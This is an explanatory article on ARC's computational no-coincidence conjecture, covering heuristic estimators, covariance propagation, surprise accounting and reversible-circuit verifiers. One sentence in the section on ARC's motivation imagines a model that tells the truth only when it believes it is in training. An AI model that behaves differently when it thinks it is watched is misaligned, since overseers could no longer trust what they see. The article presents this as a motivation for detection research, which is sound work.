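# Heuristic Arguments and the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture

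## Background: coincidences, circuits and short certificates

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is an open problem in theoretical computer science. It is roughly the claim that whenever a circuit of a certain kind has a property far too unlikely to be luck, there is a short string that points to the reason. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on making AI systems act as people intend, formulated it in 2023 and published it in February 2025 in the post *A computational no-coincidence principle*. They wanted to make precise a belief that many mathematicians hold about mathematics. They also hope to explain the behaviour of neural networks, and need to know whether such explanations exist.

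### Belief without proof

Mathematicians hold firm opinions about statements that nobody has proved. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Timothy Gowers (2023) asked where these opinions come from and why some are much firmer than others. The question matters in practice because hard problems take a great deal of time to solve, and a researcher who cannot judge which unproved statements are likely to be true will use that time badly.

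One of Gowers's main examples is π. A number is normal if its digits look random, meaning that each digit turns up a tenth of the time in the long run, each pair of digits a hundredth of the time, and so on. Nobody has proved that π is normal, or even ruled out that all its digits beyond some point are 0s and 1s. Gowers still believes that π is normal, because a bias in the digits would need a reason, and nearly all the reasons he can imagine would produce a bias that is clear within the first million digits. He cites a calculation of 62.8 trillion digits that shows no sign of bias.

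ARC also considers the opposite case, supposing that 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%. In a million random digits, the share of 3s typically differs from 10% by about 0.03 percentage points, so a difference of a full point would be more than thirty times the usual error. Anyone who learned of it would expect an explanation that made the 11% unsurprising, though perhaps not a proof. Gowers states the general belief as the no-coincidence principle, which holds that every "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics has a reason behind it.

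A reason, in the sense of the principle, can fall short of a proof. Chebyshev's bias is a striking pattern with such a reason. Every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and one would expect the primes to split evenly. Below 100, eleven leave remainder 1 and thirteen leave remainder 3, and the second group stays ahead most of the time as the count continues. The reason is roughly that the even split holds for a count that includes the squares of primes at half weight. The square of an odd prime always leaves remainder 1, so fewer primes leave that remainder. Mathematicians find this convincing, but the only known proof of the bias assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which are unproved.

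Gowers gives another example, the number e^(π√163), which is approximately 262537412640768743.99999999999925. Someone who had calculated only the first twelve decimal places would naturally mistake it for a whole number. It is so close to one because it is the sum of a series whose first two terms are the integers 640320³ and 744 and whose remaining terms are all tiny.

By Gowers's rough test, an event calls for an explanation only if it is simple to describe and seems very unlikely to someone about to do the calculation. He finds the six consecutive 9s in the first thousand digits of π surprising, but not enough to demand an explanation. The word "apparently" also matters if a coincidence is, as the philosopher Marc Lange defines it in *What Are Mathematical Coincidences?*, a combination of mathematical facts that have no common explanation. The principle then amounts to the claim that apparently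 outrageous coincidences are not coincidences.

Gowers offers experience in favour of the principle but no justification, and he admits to finding it rather mysterious that patterns in mathematics so often have explanations. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger, in *Opinion 90*, counts it among the unproved and unprovable things that most mathematicians take for granted. A commenter on the forum LessWrong called the general principle almost certainly false, because some patterns hold for a very long time before they break, some truths have only astronomically long proofs, and it would be odd if the two never occurred together. Jacob Hilton, now ARC's vice-president of research, replied that a reason need not be a proof. This answers the objection about long proofs, but the principle then depends on an undefined notion of "reason", which ARC set out to define.

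### Reasons, induction and heuristic argument

The no-coincidence principle differs from induction, the expectation that observed patterns will continue. Hilton explained the difference to another commenter, in the comments to *A computational no-coincidence principle*, with a variant of the π example. Suppose that 11% of the first million digits were 3s. By induction, one would expect about 11% in the next million as well. By the no-coincidence principle, one would expect a reason for the bias, and that reason, once found, might predict that the bias continues or that it stops. (The run of 9s in e^(π√163) stops, and the series that explains the run also explains why it ends.) If the 3s continued at 11% forever for no reason, induction would have succeeded and the principle would be false.

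Confirmed cases by themselves are weaker evidence than they look. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 4 is the sum of two odd primes, has been confirmed up to 4 × 10^18. Gowers compares it with an alternative he invented, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes except the powers of 2^1,000,000,000, none of which is. Every computation so far fits both statements. Nobody believes the alternative, because it would be false if the primes followed their usual pattern, and that would take no miracle.

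People believe Goldbach's conjecture because of a model in which each number is prime at random, with a probability that depends on its size. The simplest version needs corrections. For example, subtracting a prime other than 3 from a multiple of 3 never leaves a multiple of 3, so even multiples of 3 should split into two primes in about twice as many ways as other even numbers. With such corrections, the model predicts the number of ways almost exactly. A counterexample would need a reason that has had no visible effect on any number examined so far, yet eliminates all the expected ways of splitting some enormous number.

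This is a heuristic argument, which makes a claim likely without proving it. It starts by treating quantities as unrelated and changes its estimate whenever someone points out a relation, as with the multiples of 3. Further arguments can therefore overturn it, whereas a correct proof stays correct.

### Why ARC wants explanations

ARC's stated mission is to align future machine learning systems with human interests, and it says it is currently working to produce formal mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do. It lists five full-time researchers, including Hilton and Paul Christiano. Christiano ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI before founding ARC, and he returned to ARC as executive director in 2026.

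A neural network computes its output through long chains of arithmetic using numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts its training data. A trained network has a far lower loss than one with random weights. ARC considers this a surprising mathematical fact, like an excess of 3s in π, and the weights should contain a reason for it.

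Nobody can currently give that reason for a large model. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that he can give simple random mathematics problems to GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model, and see it solve most of them, but cannot work out the success rate by analysing how the model works. He argues that in physics and number theory, people have almost always eventually found an analysis that matches such an experiment. He wants the same for networks because someone who knows why a model does well on its training data can predict where it will stop doing well. For example, a model might tell the truth only when it believes it is in training.

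The plan depends on explanations existing and on someone being able to find them. The conjecture concerns only whether they exist. Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he sees a less than 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than producing the phenomena.

An algorithm would use the explanations, for example to flag inputs on which a model produces its output for unusual reasons. ARC does not require the explanations to be human-readable.

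The obvious alternative is to prove that a network behaves well. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues tried this on a small network trained to pick the largest of several numbers. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives ARC's conclusions from their work. A proof that checks every possible input gives the exact accuracy but is enormously long, while a trivial proof shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%. In between, proofs that used how the network works gave better guarantees for their length, but the guarantees still loosened as the proofs got shorter. This is because a proof has to allow for every way in which parts of the network might interfere with one another, even by accident, and assume the worst about each. A heuristic analysis of the same network, which estimated the interference instead of bounding it, came much closer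 to the true accuracy.

More generally, it is hard to prove that something has no structure. Freeman Dyson, writing for Edge, gave an example of a simple truth without a proof: reversing the digits of a power of two never gives a power of five. The digits of large powers of two look random, and if they are, the chance of a match shrinks so quickly with length that none should ever occur. A proof would have to rule out every hidden pattern that might produce one. Much of what happens inside a large network presumably lacks structure in the same way, with parts that are unrelated to each other, and ARC thinks that provable guarantees for such networks are unworkable in the long run. ARC instead assumes no structure by default and revises its estimate when someone points structure out. An algorithm that does this is called a heuristic estimator.

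### Circuits, ordinary and reversible

To ask whether surprising facts always have reasons, one needs a definite class of facts, and ARC chose facts about circuits. A Boolean circuit takes in bits and combines them through simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT to produce one or more output bits. Many mathematical statements can be translated into this form. For example, a circuit can read numbers k, p, q, a and b and output 1 exactly when p + q = 2k and the product ab equals neither p nor q. Goldbach's conjecture then says that for every k above 1 there are p and q above 1 for which the circuit outputs 1 for all a and b above 1. A neural network is also a circuit, since a computer carries out its arithmetic on bits.

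A small circuit from ARC shows what the reason behind an apparent coincidence can look like. Eight input bits feed two halves of seven gates each, and a final OR gate combines the outputs of the halves. The wiring looks haphazard, yet the output is TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Wherever the upper half has an AND gate, the lower half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Each input that enters one half directly enters the other through a NOT gate. By De Morgan's laws (the negation of "A and B" is "not A or not B"), the lower half always computes the opposite of the upper half, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

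The conjecture concerns a narrower class, reversible circuits, in which every gate is a bijection, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. An AND gate is not reversible, because an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10. The Toffoli gate is reversible. It takes three bits, leaves the first two alone, and flips the third exactly when the first two are both 1. So 110 becomes 111, 111 becomes 110, and the other six combinations stay as they are, which means that applying the gate twice restores the input. A circuit built entirely from reversible gates shuffles its possible inputs among themselves. ARC prefers such circuits because random ones seem to behave like random shuffles, which gives the phrase "by chance" a clear meaning. Reversible circuits can also have short reasons for their behavior. As a LessWrong commenter pointed out, a circuit of Toffoli gates alone,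 however large, always sends the all-zeros string to itself, because a Toffoli gate changes nothing unless two of its input bits are 1.

### Certificates and advice

A computer can settle any question about a circuit with eight inputs by trying all 256 cases. A circuit with 300 inputs has more cases than there are atoms in the observable universe, so we need a shorter way to verify an answer. Complexity theory studies which questions have short certificates that a computer can check quickly. Here "short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question.

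NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have such certificates, and coNP is the class whose "no" answers have them. For example, 8,633 has a factor between 2 and 90, and the certificate is 89, which one division confirms. The certificate that 8,633 has no factor between 2 and 80 is its full factorisation, 89 × 97. A computer can quickly check that 89 and 97 are prime, so the only factors of 8,633 are 1, 89, 97 and itself. Questions of this kind therefore belong to both classes, which Gowers notes is rare among natural problems in NP.

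Circuits seem harder to certify. The question "does any input make this circuit output FALSE?" is in NP, because one such input proves a "yes". A "no" means that the circuit outputs TRUE on every input, and nobody knows a type of short certificate that works for all such circuits. The matched halves provide one for ARC's example, but only because its designer built it that way. If every "no" had a short certificate, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe they are different, and Hilton says ARC's researchers do too. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) applies theorems from complexity theory to mathematics in general, and argues that they make mathematical practice as Gowers describes it look strange.

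ARC therefore asks for something weaker than a certificate. An advice string is a short string that comes with a circuit, and a verifier is a fast algorithm that reads both and accepts or rejects. The string has to supply evidence that the circuit might have the property in question. The verifier may accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as it does not accept too many random ones. For the eight-input circuit, a string could record only how the NOT gates in one half match those in the other. This proves nothing about the output, and it raises the estimated chance of TRUE on a random input only from 75% to about 78%. But the match covers fifteen pairs of positions, and only about one random circuit in 33,000 would have it, so a verifier could reasonably accept this evidence even though a proof checker would have to reject it.

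## How heuristic estimators work

A heuristic estimator is a program that can use partial evidence that a proof checker cannot, such as the matching NOT gates in the eight-input circuit. It returns a number and revises it as more evidence comes in. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) described what such a program should do in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, but they did not have a general one. Most of the difficulty lies in combining several arguments into one sensible estimate.

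### Inputs, output and revision

An estimator takes two inputs. The first is a formal expression Y for a real number, such as the number of primes below a billion or the probability that a given circuit outputs 1. The second is a set Π of arguments in some formal language. The estimator returns one number, G(Y | Π), which is its best guess at Y given those arguments. If Y is a statement, it counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, and the guess is treated as the probability that Y is true.

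The estimator must return a number even when Π is empty. It does not search for arguments itself, just as a proof checker does not search for proofs, so the quality of its estimates depends on the arguments that people or other programs supply. Π is a set because no single heuristic argument settles a question. If Alice has a reason to think a statement is true and Bob has a reason to think it is false, the estimate should reflect both.

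Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, illustrate this with square roots. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no arguments, each digit is treated as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 4.5 per digit and 90 in total. Given a proof that √101 begins 10.049875, the estimator should replace one 4.5 with 5 and leave the other nineteen unchanged, which gives 90.5. The sixth digit of √102 is 4, and a proof of that brings the estimate back to 90. With proofs for all twenty digits, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

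The first of those proofs was correct but moved the estimate away from 78. A rule that every valid argument must improve the estimate would therefore be too strong, and the 2022 paper rejects it.

### What a good estimator should satisfy

In 2022 Christiano and colleagues asked for six properties instead:

- **Constants.** If the expression is just a number c, the estimate is c.
- **Linearity.** G(aX + bY | Π) = a·G(X | Π) + b·G(Y | Π) for any constants a and b.
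- **Respect for proofs.** If there is a proof that Y ≥ 0, some argument π corresponds to it, and G(Y | Π) ≥ 0 for every Π that contains π.
- **Irrelevant arguments.** Adding an argument that has no bearing on Y leaves the estimate of Y unchanged.
- **Order and repetition.** Shuffling or repeating the arguments changes nothing.
- **Presumption of independence.** If Π contains no reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π)·G(Y | Π).

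The properties about irrelevant arguments and independence are informal, since nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "a reason to think". The formal properties still rule out some natural estimators. For example, suppose that arguments are proofs of upper and lower bounds, and the estimator returns the midpoint of the best bounds proved so far. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of the four products AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B) equals 1, so they sum to 1. But the estimator gives each product 1/2, so its estimates sum to 2. A sensible estimator would give each product 1/4.

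Random sampling also fits the bare definition. A program could run a circuit on a thousand random inputs and return the average output, and for many purposes that would be more convincing than any heuristic argument. But ARC wants what the 2022 paper calls a deductive estimator. A sampler gives the same answer if someone scrambles the circuit to hide its structure without changing what it computes, so its answer contains no information about why the circuit behaves as it does. Sampling also fails for very rare events. Distinguishing a probability of 2^−256 from one of 2^−512 would take about 2^256 samples, whereas an argument based on the circuit's structure may do it quickly.

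The difference also shows up in the sum of digits. If the first nine digits all turned out to be 7, a sampler would conclude that the rest are probably high too. A deductive estimator would change its estimates for those nine digits to 7 and keep its estimate of 4.5 for each of the others. The paper could not define this distinction formally.

### How far an argument should move an estimate

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Around a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, about one x in (ln N)² would start a pair, giving roughly N/(ln N)² pairs below N. This count grows without limit, so the estimated probability that there are infinitely many twin primes is 1.

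The two events are related. A prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. A prime x above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, x + 2 is a multiple of 3. So x + 2 has a 1/2 chance of not being a multiple of 3, compared with 2/3 for a random number, which lowers the estimate by a factor of 3/4. The prime 5 contributes a factor of 15/16, the prime 7 a factor of 35/36, and so on. The product of all these factors, including the initial doubling, is about 1.32.

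Hardy and Littlewood conjectured that nothing else matters in the long run. An argument that moved the estimate much further would contradict their conjecture, which would be a major surprise in number theory. If an estimate did move that far, the estimator had most likely incorporated a bad argument.

Some large revisions are legitimate, however. The same first step, applied to pairs x and x + 1, also gives N/(ln N)² prime pairs, and infinitely many of them with probability 1. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. A conclusion with probability 1 can therefore still be overturned by an argument that nobody had thought of, because the probability allows only for ordinary random scatter around the estimate. For example, the simple estimate for twin pairs between 10,000 and 10,100 is about one, and there are four.

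Fermat's equation a³ + b³ = c³ is a harder case. Treating sums of two cubes as unrelated to cubes gives a solution in positive whole numbers with probability 1, although solutions should be very sparse. In fact there are none. An identity known centuries before Fermat's last theorem was proved turns any solution into a larger one, and careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to arise this way from smaller ones. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0. The 2022 paper describes this as peculiar to the equation. For a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, the same style of argument also predicts infinitely many sparse solutions, and one was found in 1988, disproving Euler's conjecture that there were none.

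The paper's other main example is whether SHA-256, a widely used function that scrambles data into 256 bits, maps any 256-bit string to 256 zeros. If the inputs to every operation inside the function are independent, each string does so with probability 2^−256. With 2^256 strings, the chance that at least one works is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Hashing a single string and finding some other output is also an argument, and it lowers the estimate by an amount on the order of 2^−256. An argument that shifted the estimate by 2^−128 would be a major development in cryptanalysis, even though the change is tiny. Shifting it that far by hashing strings one at a time would take roughly 2^128 hashes.

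Christiano and colleagues turned this into a test. If experts would be astonished to see an informal argument for the value μ overturned, that argument should have a formal version π such that G(Y | Π) stays close to μ for every set Π that contains π, even if an adversary chose the rest of Π. How close it must stay depends on the problem, as the two examples show. They intended to test proposals on a large private set of cases, because a programmer could pass any fixed list of cases by writing the answers into the estimator.

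They estimated from a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned against taking the figure too seriously because, without a formal estimator, nobody could check how often equally convincing arguments support false claims.

### Covariance propagation on a circuit

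Circuits are a simpler setting for this, because a short list of gates computes every quantity. Let z1, z2 and z3 be fair random bits, and let a = z1 AND z2, b = z2 AND z3 and x = a AND b. Each of a and b is 1 with probability 1/4, so treating them as independent gives an estimate of 1/16 for the probability that x is 1. But x is 1 exactly when all three bits are 1, which has probability 1/8. The estimate is half the true value because a and b share the input z2.

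The covariance of two quantities, E[ab] − E[a]E[b], measures how far they depart from this kind of independence. Here it is 1/8 − 1/16 = 1/16, and adding it to the first estimate gives 1/8. But this calculation is circular, because E[ab] is the probability we wanted to estimate. Covariance propagation instead finds the covariance from the wiring.

The 2022 paper states the method for circuits that add and multiply real numbers, with inputs that follow a normal distribution. The rules carry over to bits, because AND multiplies two bits and NOT subtracts a bit from 1. Write μ for a mean. When a gate computes k = i × j, the rules are:

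- μ(k) = μ(i)·μ(j) + Cov(i, j)
- Cov(k, l) = μ(j)·Cov(i, l) + μ(i)·Cov(j, l), for each earlier value l

The rule for the mean is exact. The rule for the covariance omits any interaction among i, j and l beyond their pairwise covariances, which amounts to assuming that the three are jointly normal. The calculation for the example circuit is below.

1. Each input has mean 1/2 and variance 1/4, and different inputs have covariance 0.
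2. For a = z1 × z2, the mean is 1/4. Its covariance with z2 is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and its covariance with z3 is 0.
3. For b = z2 × z3, the mean is 1/4. Its covariance with a is 1/2 × 1/8 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/16.
4. For x = a × b, the mean is 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/16 = 1/8, which is correct.

A circuit with a million gates has about half a trillion pairs of values, and most of their covariances may not matter. In a sparse version of the method, an argument is a list of pairs to track, and the algorithm sets all other covariances to 0. In the example, three entries are enough: the variance of z2, the covariance of z2 with a, and the covariance of a with b. Together they capture how z2 affects both inputs to the last gate. If any of them is missing, the estimate stays at 1/16.

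The method can estimate a negative probability even for a circuit with only two inputs. Keep a = z1 AND z2, let n = (NOT z1) AND (NOT z2), and let y = a AND n. Since a requires both inputs to be 1 and n requires both to be 0, y is always 0. The mean of n is 1/4. The covariance of a with NOT z1 is −1/8, and so is its covariance with NOT z2, so the rule gives Cov(n, a) = 1/2 × (−1/8) + 1/2 × (−1/8) = −1/8. The estimated probability that y is 1 is then 1/4 × 1/4 − 1/8 = −1/16, which is as far from the true value of 0 as the independence estimate of 1/16.

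The error comes from a three-way interaction among NOT z1, NOT z2 and a, which pairwise covariances do not capture. Sparsity did not contribute, because the algorithm tracked every pair in this circuit. The interaction is measured by a joint cumulant, a generalisation of the covariance to three or more quantities. Here it equals 1/16, and adding it brings the estimate for y to exactly 0. Cumulant propagation, which ARC has since applied to neural networks, tracks such higher-order terms and assumes that the untracked ones are 0. Christiano and colleagues reported that it usually improves the estimates but takes more computation. It still gives probabilities outside 0 to 1 for some Boolean circuits, and negative estimates for squares.

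Setting unknown covariances to 0 can produce a negative estimate for the average of a square, which is impossible. Suppose that X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, that Cov(X, Y) and Cov(Y, Z) are both 0.9, and that nobody has computed Cov(X, Z). If Cov(X, Z) is set to 0, the estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2. X and Z are both close to Y, so they must be close to each other, and 0 is a poor default. The distribution that adds the least structure to the known values has Cov(X, Z) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42.

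This repair slows the algorithm only moderately for covariances. For interactions among more quantities, the authors knew of no repair that avoids an exponential slowdown. They also considered replacing every negative estimate with 0, but this would discard everything that went into the estimate, and a simple version breaks linearity. Cumulant propagation therefore satisfies all the properties on their list except respect for proofs. In 2022 they thought a better algorithm probably existed, and finding it was their research priority.

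### Errors an estimator should not predict

Some bad estimators also satisfy both linearity and respect for proofs. Eric Neyman, an author of both papers, found one for Boolean circuits that uses linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints), but uninformative arguments change its estimates. In 2024 Christiano and colleagues looked for another property that would exclude such estimators.

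They started from the idea that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. A forecaster who expects to raise an estimate tomorrow, after reading some report, should raise it today. The corresponding requirement is iterated estimation:

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′) whenever Π′ is a subset of Π.

In the square root example, suppose the estimator has the proof for √101 but not the one for √102, and its estimate of the sum is 90.5. Its prediction of what its estimate will be once it also has the proof for √102 should also be 90.5.

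A companion requirement, error orthogonality, concerns other quantities as well. The error Y − G(Y | Π) should have no correlation, in the estimator's own estimation, with its guess at any quantity X that uses only arguments from Π. Formally,

G( (Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂ ) = 0 whenever Π₁ and Π₂ are subsets of Π.

If this failed, adding some multiple of the guess at X would improve the guess at Y, and the estimator should already include that adjustment. The condition on subsets is necessary. For example, let X be the sixth digit of √101, let Π and Π₁ be empty, and let Π₂ contain the proof for √101. The outer estimate of Y is then 90.5, the inner one is 90, and the guess at X is 4.5. The result is 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25, only because the outer estimate uses more information than the inner one.

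Both requirements are attractive, but neither helps much in finding G. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special rule that returns G(Y | Π′) as the estimate of G(Y | Π) given Π′. This rule would not make G any better at estimating. Both requirements are also only about G's estimates of its own output, so they do not determine what G should return for any simple expression.

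The alternative was to judge an estimator's errors over a probability distribution of problems. An estimator f of a quantity Y is accurate with respect to a quantity X if the average of (Y − f)·X over the distribution is 0. Equivalently, adding a multiple of X to f never lowers the average squared error. For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator f = 3c₂ is right on average, and multiplying it by a constant would not improve it. But its error is 2c₁, so it is not accurate with respect to c₁.

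This suggests merging arguments by linear regression. If each argument yields its own estimate, the regression finds the weighted sum of the estimates that is accurate with respect to all of them. The regression requires the correlations between the estimates, which the paper shows can be very hard to compute.

Its test case is the average of a product of n correlated normal variables with mean 0. For four variables the answer is

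Cov(1,2)·Cov(3,4) + Cov(1,3)·Cov(2,4) + Cov(1,4)·Cov(2,3),

with one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. For twenty variables there are more than 650 million terms. An argument can add up a well-organised subset of them quickly, for example by pairing variables only within blocks of four. To merge two such arguments by regression, over problems with random covariances, one must count the pairings that both subsets contain. Christiano and colleagues proved that this count is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Nobody knows a fast method for that.

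The theorem covers only merges that are weighted sums, but the authors conjectured that no fast merge of any kind is exactly accurate. They also found a sampling algorithm that is approximately accurate. Its running time grows as the two estimates become harder to tell apart, and it can be exponentially long when two huge subsets differ by a single pairing. A variant of regression seemed likely to remove this dependence, but one could probably improve its estimates just by rescaling them.

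A different kind of counterexample involves the permanent of a matrix. To compute the permanent, choose an entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products over all possible choices. One quick estimate uses only the row sums, and equals the average permanent over all ways of shuffling the entries within each row. Another uses only the column sums, and a third uses only the sum of the whole matrix. Regression merges the three accurately over matrices with random normal entries. But for a 3 × 3 matrix with a single 1 and eight 0s, the merged estimate is about −0.002. The permanent of a matrix without negative entries cannot be negative, and here it is 0.

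A natural merge without this fault multiplies the row estimate by the column estimate and divides by the whole-matrix estimate. This is the same as multiplying the whole-matrix estimate by two corrections, one because the entries must come from different rows and one because they must come from different columns. For the matrix with a single 1, the merge correctly returns 0. But it fails the accuracy tests, which are about adding corrections rather than multiplying them. A test that rejects the sensible estimator and passes the other one is probably a bad test, and the authors dropped accuracy as a requirement. They also objected more generally that the choice of distribution is arbitrary, since a best guess about one matrix should not depend on which other matrices someone might have asked about.

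The 2024 paper therefore ends without a property that satisfied its authors, though they still thought it plausible that some further property, together with linearity and respect for proofs, would pin down a reasonable G. Of the two case studies, the permanent seems more damaging to accuracy, because the hardness theorem shows only that an exact merge is computationally hard.

### Selectively chosen arguments

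Even an estimator that merged arguments perfectly could be misled by someone who chose which arguments to supply. The twenty digits in the square-root example add up to 78. Nine of them are 5 or higher, and those nine add up to 60. Proofs of only those nine digits bring the estimate to 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5. Proofs of only the other eleven, which add up to 18, bring it to 58.5. Both estimates are wrong, although every proof is correct and the estimator has followed the rules each time.

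A deductive estimator reduces this problem, since each proof changes only its own term, but does not eliminate it. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues accepted that anyone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find some. The 2024 paper leaves open how an estimator should handle them. It could simply return 109.5, or it could be required to detect that someone had selected the high digits. If it returns 109.5, we need a separate measure of an argument's quality that gives a low score to a list of hand-picked terms.

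### Surprise accounting

ARC's proposed measure is surprise accounting. It counts surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing the way it had to. The total has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The surprise of an explanation is the number of things in it that had to work out for no apparent reason. The remaining surprise depends on how likely the fact was to arise by chance, given the explanation. An explanation is good if the sum of the two is low. The Alignment Research Center demonstrates the method on the eight-input circuit that always outputs TRUE.

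| Explanation | Bits spent on it | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates of the two halves also match | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| AND and OR also swap between the halves | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 inputs could have given TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three times in four. Specifying that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit, and it lowers the surprise of each TRUE from 1 bit to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits.

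The pattern of NOT gates takes fifteen more bits to describe, one for each matching pair, and removes 15.08 bits of surprise over the 256 inputs, a net reduction of only 0.08 bits. Together with the seven swaps of AND and OR, which take seven bits to describe, it leaves no surprise about the output. The total of 23 bits corresponds to a chance of about one in eight million that a random circuit of the same shape would have all these matches.

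The method also helps to decide when to stop looking for a better explanation. The designer of this circuit made one half at random and copied it in negated form, so there should be no shorter explanation. In general, if the total surprise equals the amount of optimisation that went into producing the fact, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. If a neural network has simply memorised some facts, a table of those facts may be the best explanation of its answers.

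The measure is useful in the search for arguments because it favours a short argument that explains Y over one that works through Y's terms one by one. It would not correct an estimator that had already received the nine high digits, which would still return 109.5. For neural networks, ARC plans to start from a general-purpose explanation with adjustable parameters and tune them to minimise total surprise. It expects to do this while the network is training, to account for how training shaped the network.

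The bits are easy to count in the circuit because each gate was a choice between two options. It is much less clear what counts as a coincidence in an arbitrary argument. The 2022 paper proposed using the argument's length as the measure, but acknowledged that this was too crude.

The problem with checking every case is length. Trying all 2^n inputs is a valid proof that a circuit with n inputs always outputs 1. But each of the 2^n steps works out for no apparent reason, so the proof is as surprising as the fact it was supposed to explain. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggested in 2022 that a true statement should have an argument whose length, plus whatever surprise remains, is not much greater than the length of the statement, with some allowance for the length of any arguments against it. They could not test this because it refers to an estimator that nobody has. The 2025 conjecture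 still requires a short reason but replaces the estimator with a verifier, which only has to accept or reject.

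## The conjecture, clause by clause

The conjecture is about reversible circuits with 3n wires, where n is any positive whole number. Each wire carries one bit, so the circuit turns 3n input bits into 3n output bits. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros leads to an output ending in n zeros. The Alignment Research Center conjectures that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, which reads a reversible circuit C and an advice string π and then accepts or rejects, such that:

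1. For every circuit C with property P, there is a string π, of length polynomial in the size of C, with which V accepts C.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no such string.

An algorithm that always accepts meets the first condition, and one that always rejects meets the second, so the difficulty is meeting both with the same algorithm.

### The wires and the property

An input ending in n zeros has 2n free bits, so there are 2^(2n) such inputs. If the circuit shuffled strings at random, each would have a 1 in 2^n chance of being an exception, meaning that its output also ends in n zeros, and there would be about 2^n exceptions. Property P requires that there are none, which would happen by chance with probability roughly e^(−2^n).

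For n = 1, the circuit has three wires, and P means that all four inputs ending in 0 go to outputs ending in 1. For n = 100, we would expect about 2^100 exceptions, and P means that there are none.

The property would be unremarkable with fewer wires. On 2n wires, only 2^n inputs end in n zeros, so a random shuffle would have one exception on average, and about 37% (1/e) of random shuffles would have none. On 3n wires, a random shuffle has an enormous number of exceptions, but finding one by trying random inputs that end in n zeros would still take about 2^n attempts.

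Some circuits have P for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit with only a NOT gate on the last wire turns any input ending in n zeros into an output ending in 1, so it has no exceptions.

### The verifier and its advice

V must be a single algorithm that works for circuits of every size. If V could be different for each circuit, the conjecture would be trivial, because each V could have the right answer built in.

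The conjecture must also limit the length of π, because V's running time may grow with that length as well as with the size of the circuit. An exponentially long π would give V enough time to run the circuit on all 2^(2n) inputs and check P directly. The conjecture allows any polynomial length, but ARC thinks near-linear length is probably enough, meaning a length proportional to the circuit's size apart from logarithmic factors.

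For the circuit of NOT gates, V needs no advice, because it can recognise the pattern itself. But suppose someone replaces small groups of gates with equivalent groups, thousands of times, until the pattern is unrecognisable. Then π could list the replacements in reverse, and V could follow them back to the original circuit.

Such lists are probably not enough for every circuit. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (Jordan, 2013) showed that deciding whether two reversible circuits agree on all inputs is as hard as any problem in coNP. A finite set of replacement rules connects any two Toffoli circuits that agree, but if NP and coNP differ, some pairs need a chain of replacements longer than any polynomial. V has to accept every circuit with P, including any that only a chain that long can turn into a simple circuit, so it would need to accept other kinds of reason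 too.

The condition must hold for every circuit with P, and the evidence for it so far comes from small cases. Neyman reports that when ARC generated small random circuits with P, it was immediately clear from looking at them why they had it.

ARC also concedes that its formal statement is weaker than the belief that motivates it. The conjecture does not require π to describe the circuit's structure, so some V might meet both conditions with strings that don't describe it.

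### What counts as a random circuit

ARC gives one way to draw a random circuit. The circuit has n² layers, and each layer has n gates with three inputs and three outputs. In every layer, the 3n wires go to the gates at random, with each wire entering exactly one gate. Each gate is equally likely to be any of the 8! = 40,320 bijections on three bits. For n = 10, the circuit has 30 wires, 100 layers and 1,000 gates.

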